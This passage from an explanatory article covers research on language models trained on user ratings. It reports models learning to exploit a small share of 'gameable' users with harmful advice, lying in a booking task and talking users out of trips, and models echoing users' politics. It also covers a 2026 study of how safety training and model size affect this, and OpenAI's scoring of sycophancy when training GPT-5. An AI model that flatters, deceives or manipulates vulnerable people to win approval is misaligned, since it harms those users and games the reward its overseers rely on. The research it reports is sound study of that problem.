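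A model can exploit 2% of users without losing any reward from the other 98%, so it earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently. The training method may also have given the rare cases extra weight. Each round sampled 160 conversations and trained the model on the ten with the highest ratings and the ten with the lowest. If 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations involve them. If all three earned top ratings, they would make up almost a third of the positive examples.

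Adding human comparisons about helpfulness and safety improved scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the comparisons made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

### When safety training helps

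In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Training compared five of a model's responses to the same prompt, so the model could learn only from behaviour it already produced. Eshuijs and colleagues contrast this with the earlier method, which could pick one rare harmful response from a large pool.

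The study measured how much more harmful the models' answers were for gameable users than for others. With the therapy chatbot, larger models did less harm (rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). With a general chatbot giving similar advice, larger models did more harm (+0.81) and echoed users' politics more (+0.72).

Telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and greater harm. Larger models were safer than smaller ones, as in the therapy setting, only after the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they also seem better at noticing and exploiting a user's approval-seeking tone.

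Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training did about as much harm in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little or none. The protection therefore came from safety training, not size alone. The models' initial behaviour did not predict how long that behaviour would last. Three Qwen models started with no difference between the two groups of users, but the one with 4 billion parameters ended up more harmful than two smaller models.

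The models did not have to do harm to earn a high reward. In both advice settings, asking the user questions also tended to raise the rating, so a model could please gameable users without encouraging them. But the ratings are uncertain, and real users might reward different behaviour. When a second language model rated the same responses from the user's point of view, its score was within one point of the first model's on the ten-point scale only 12% of the time.

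### Sycophancy as a reward signal

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, then used those scores as part of the reward when training GPT-5, released in August 2025. In the invented example, the flattering reply wins by 0.06 when ratings have a weight of 0.4. A flattery penalty of more than 0.06 would make the candid reply win again, provided that the scorer recognised the flattery.

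On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early trials, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The trials are stronger evidence because they did not rely on a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI added further tests in October 2025, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It still has not published the weights it gives to user feedback.

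Reducing sycophancy also had a commercial cost, because some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and cited a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still used it every day. The protesters may have valued real warmth, flattery or both, and a thumbs-up does not distinguish between them. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when they are wrong.
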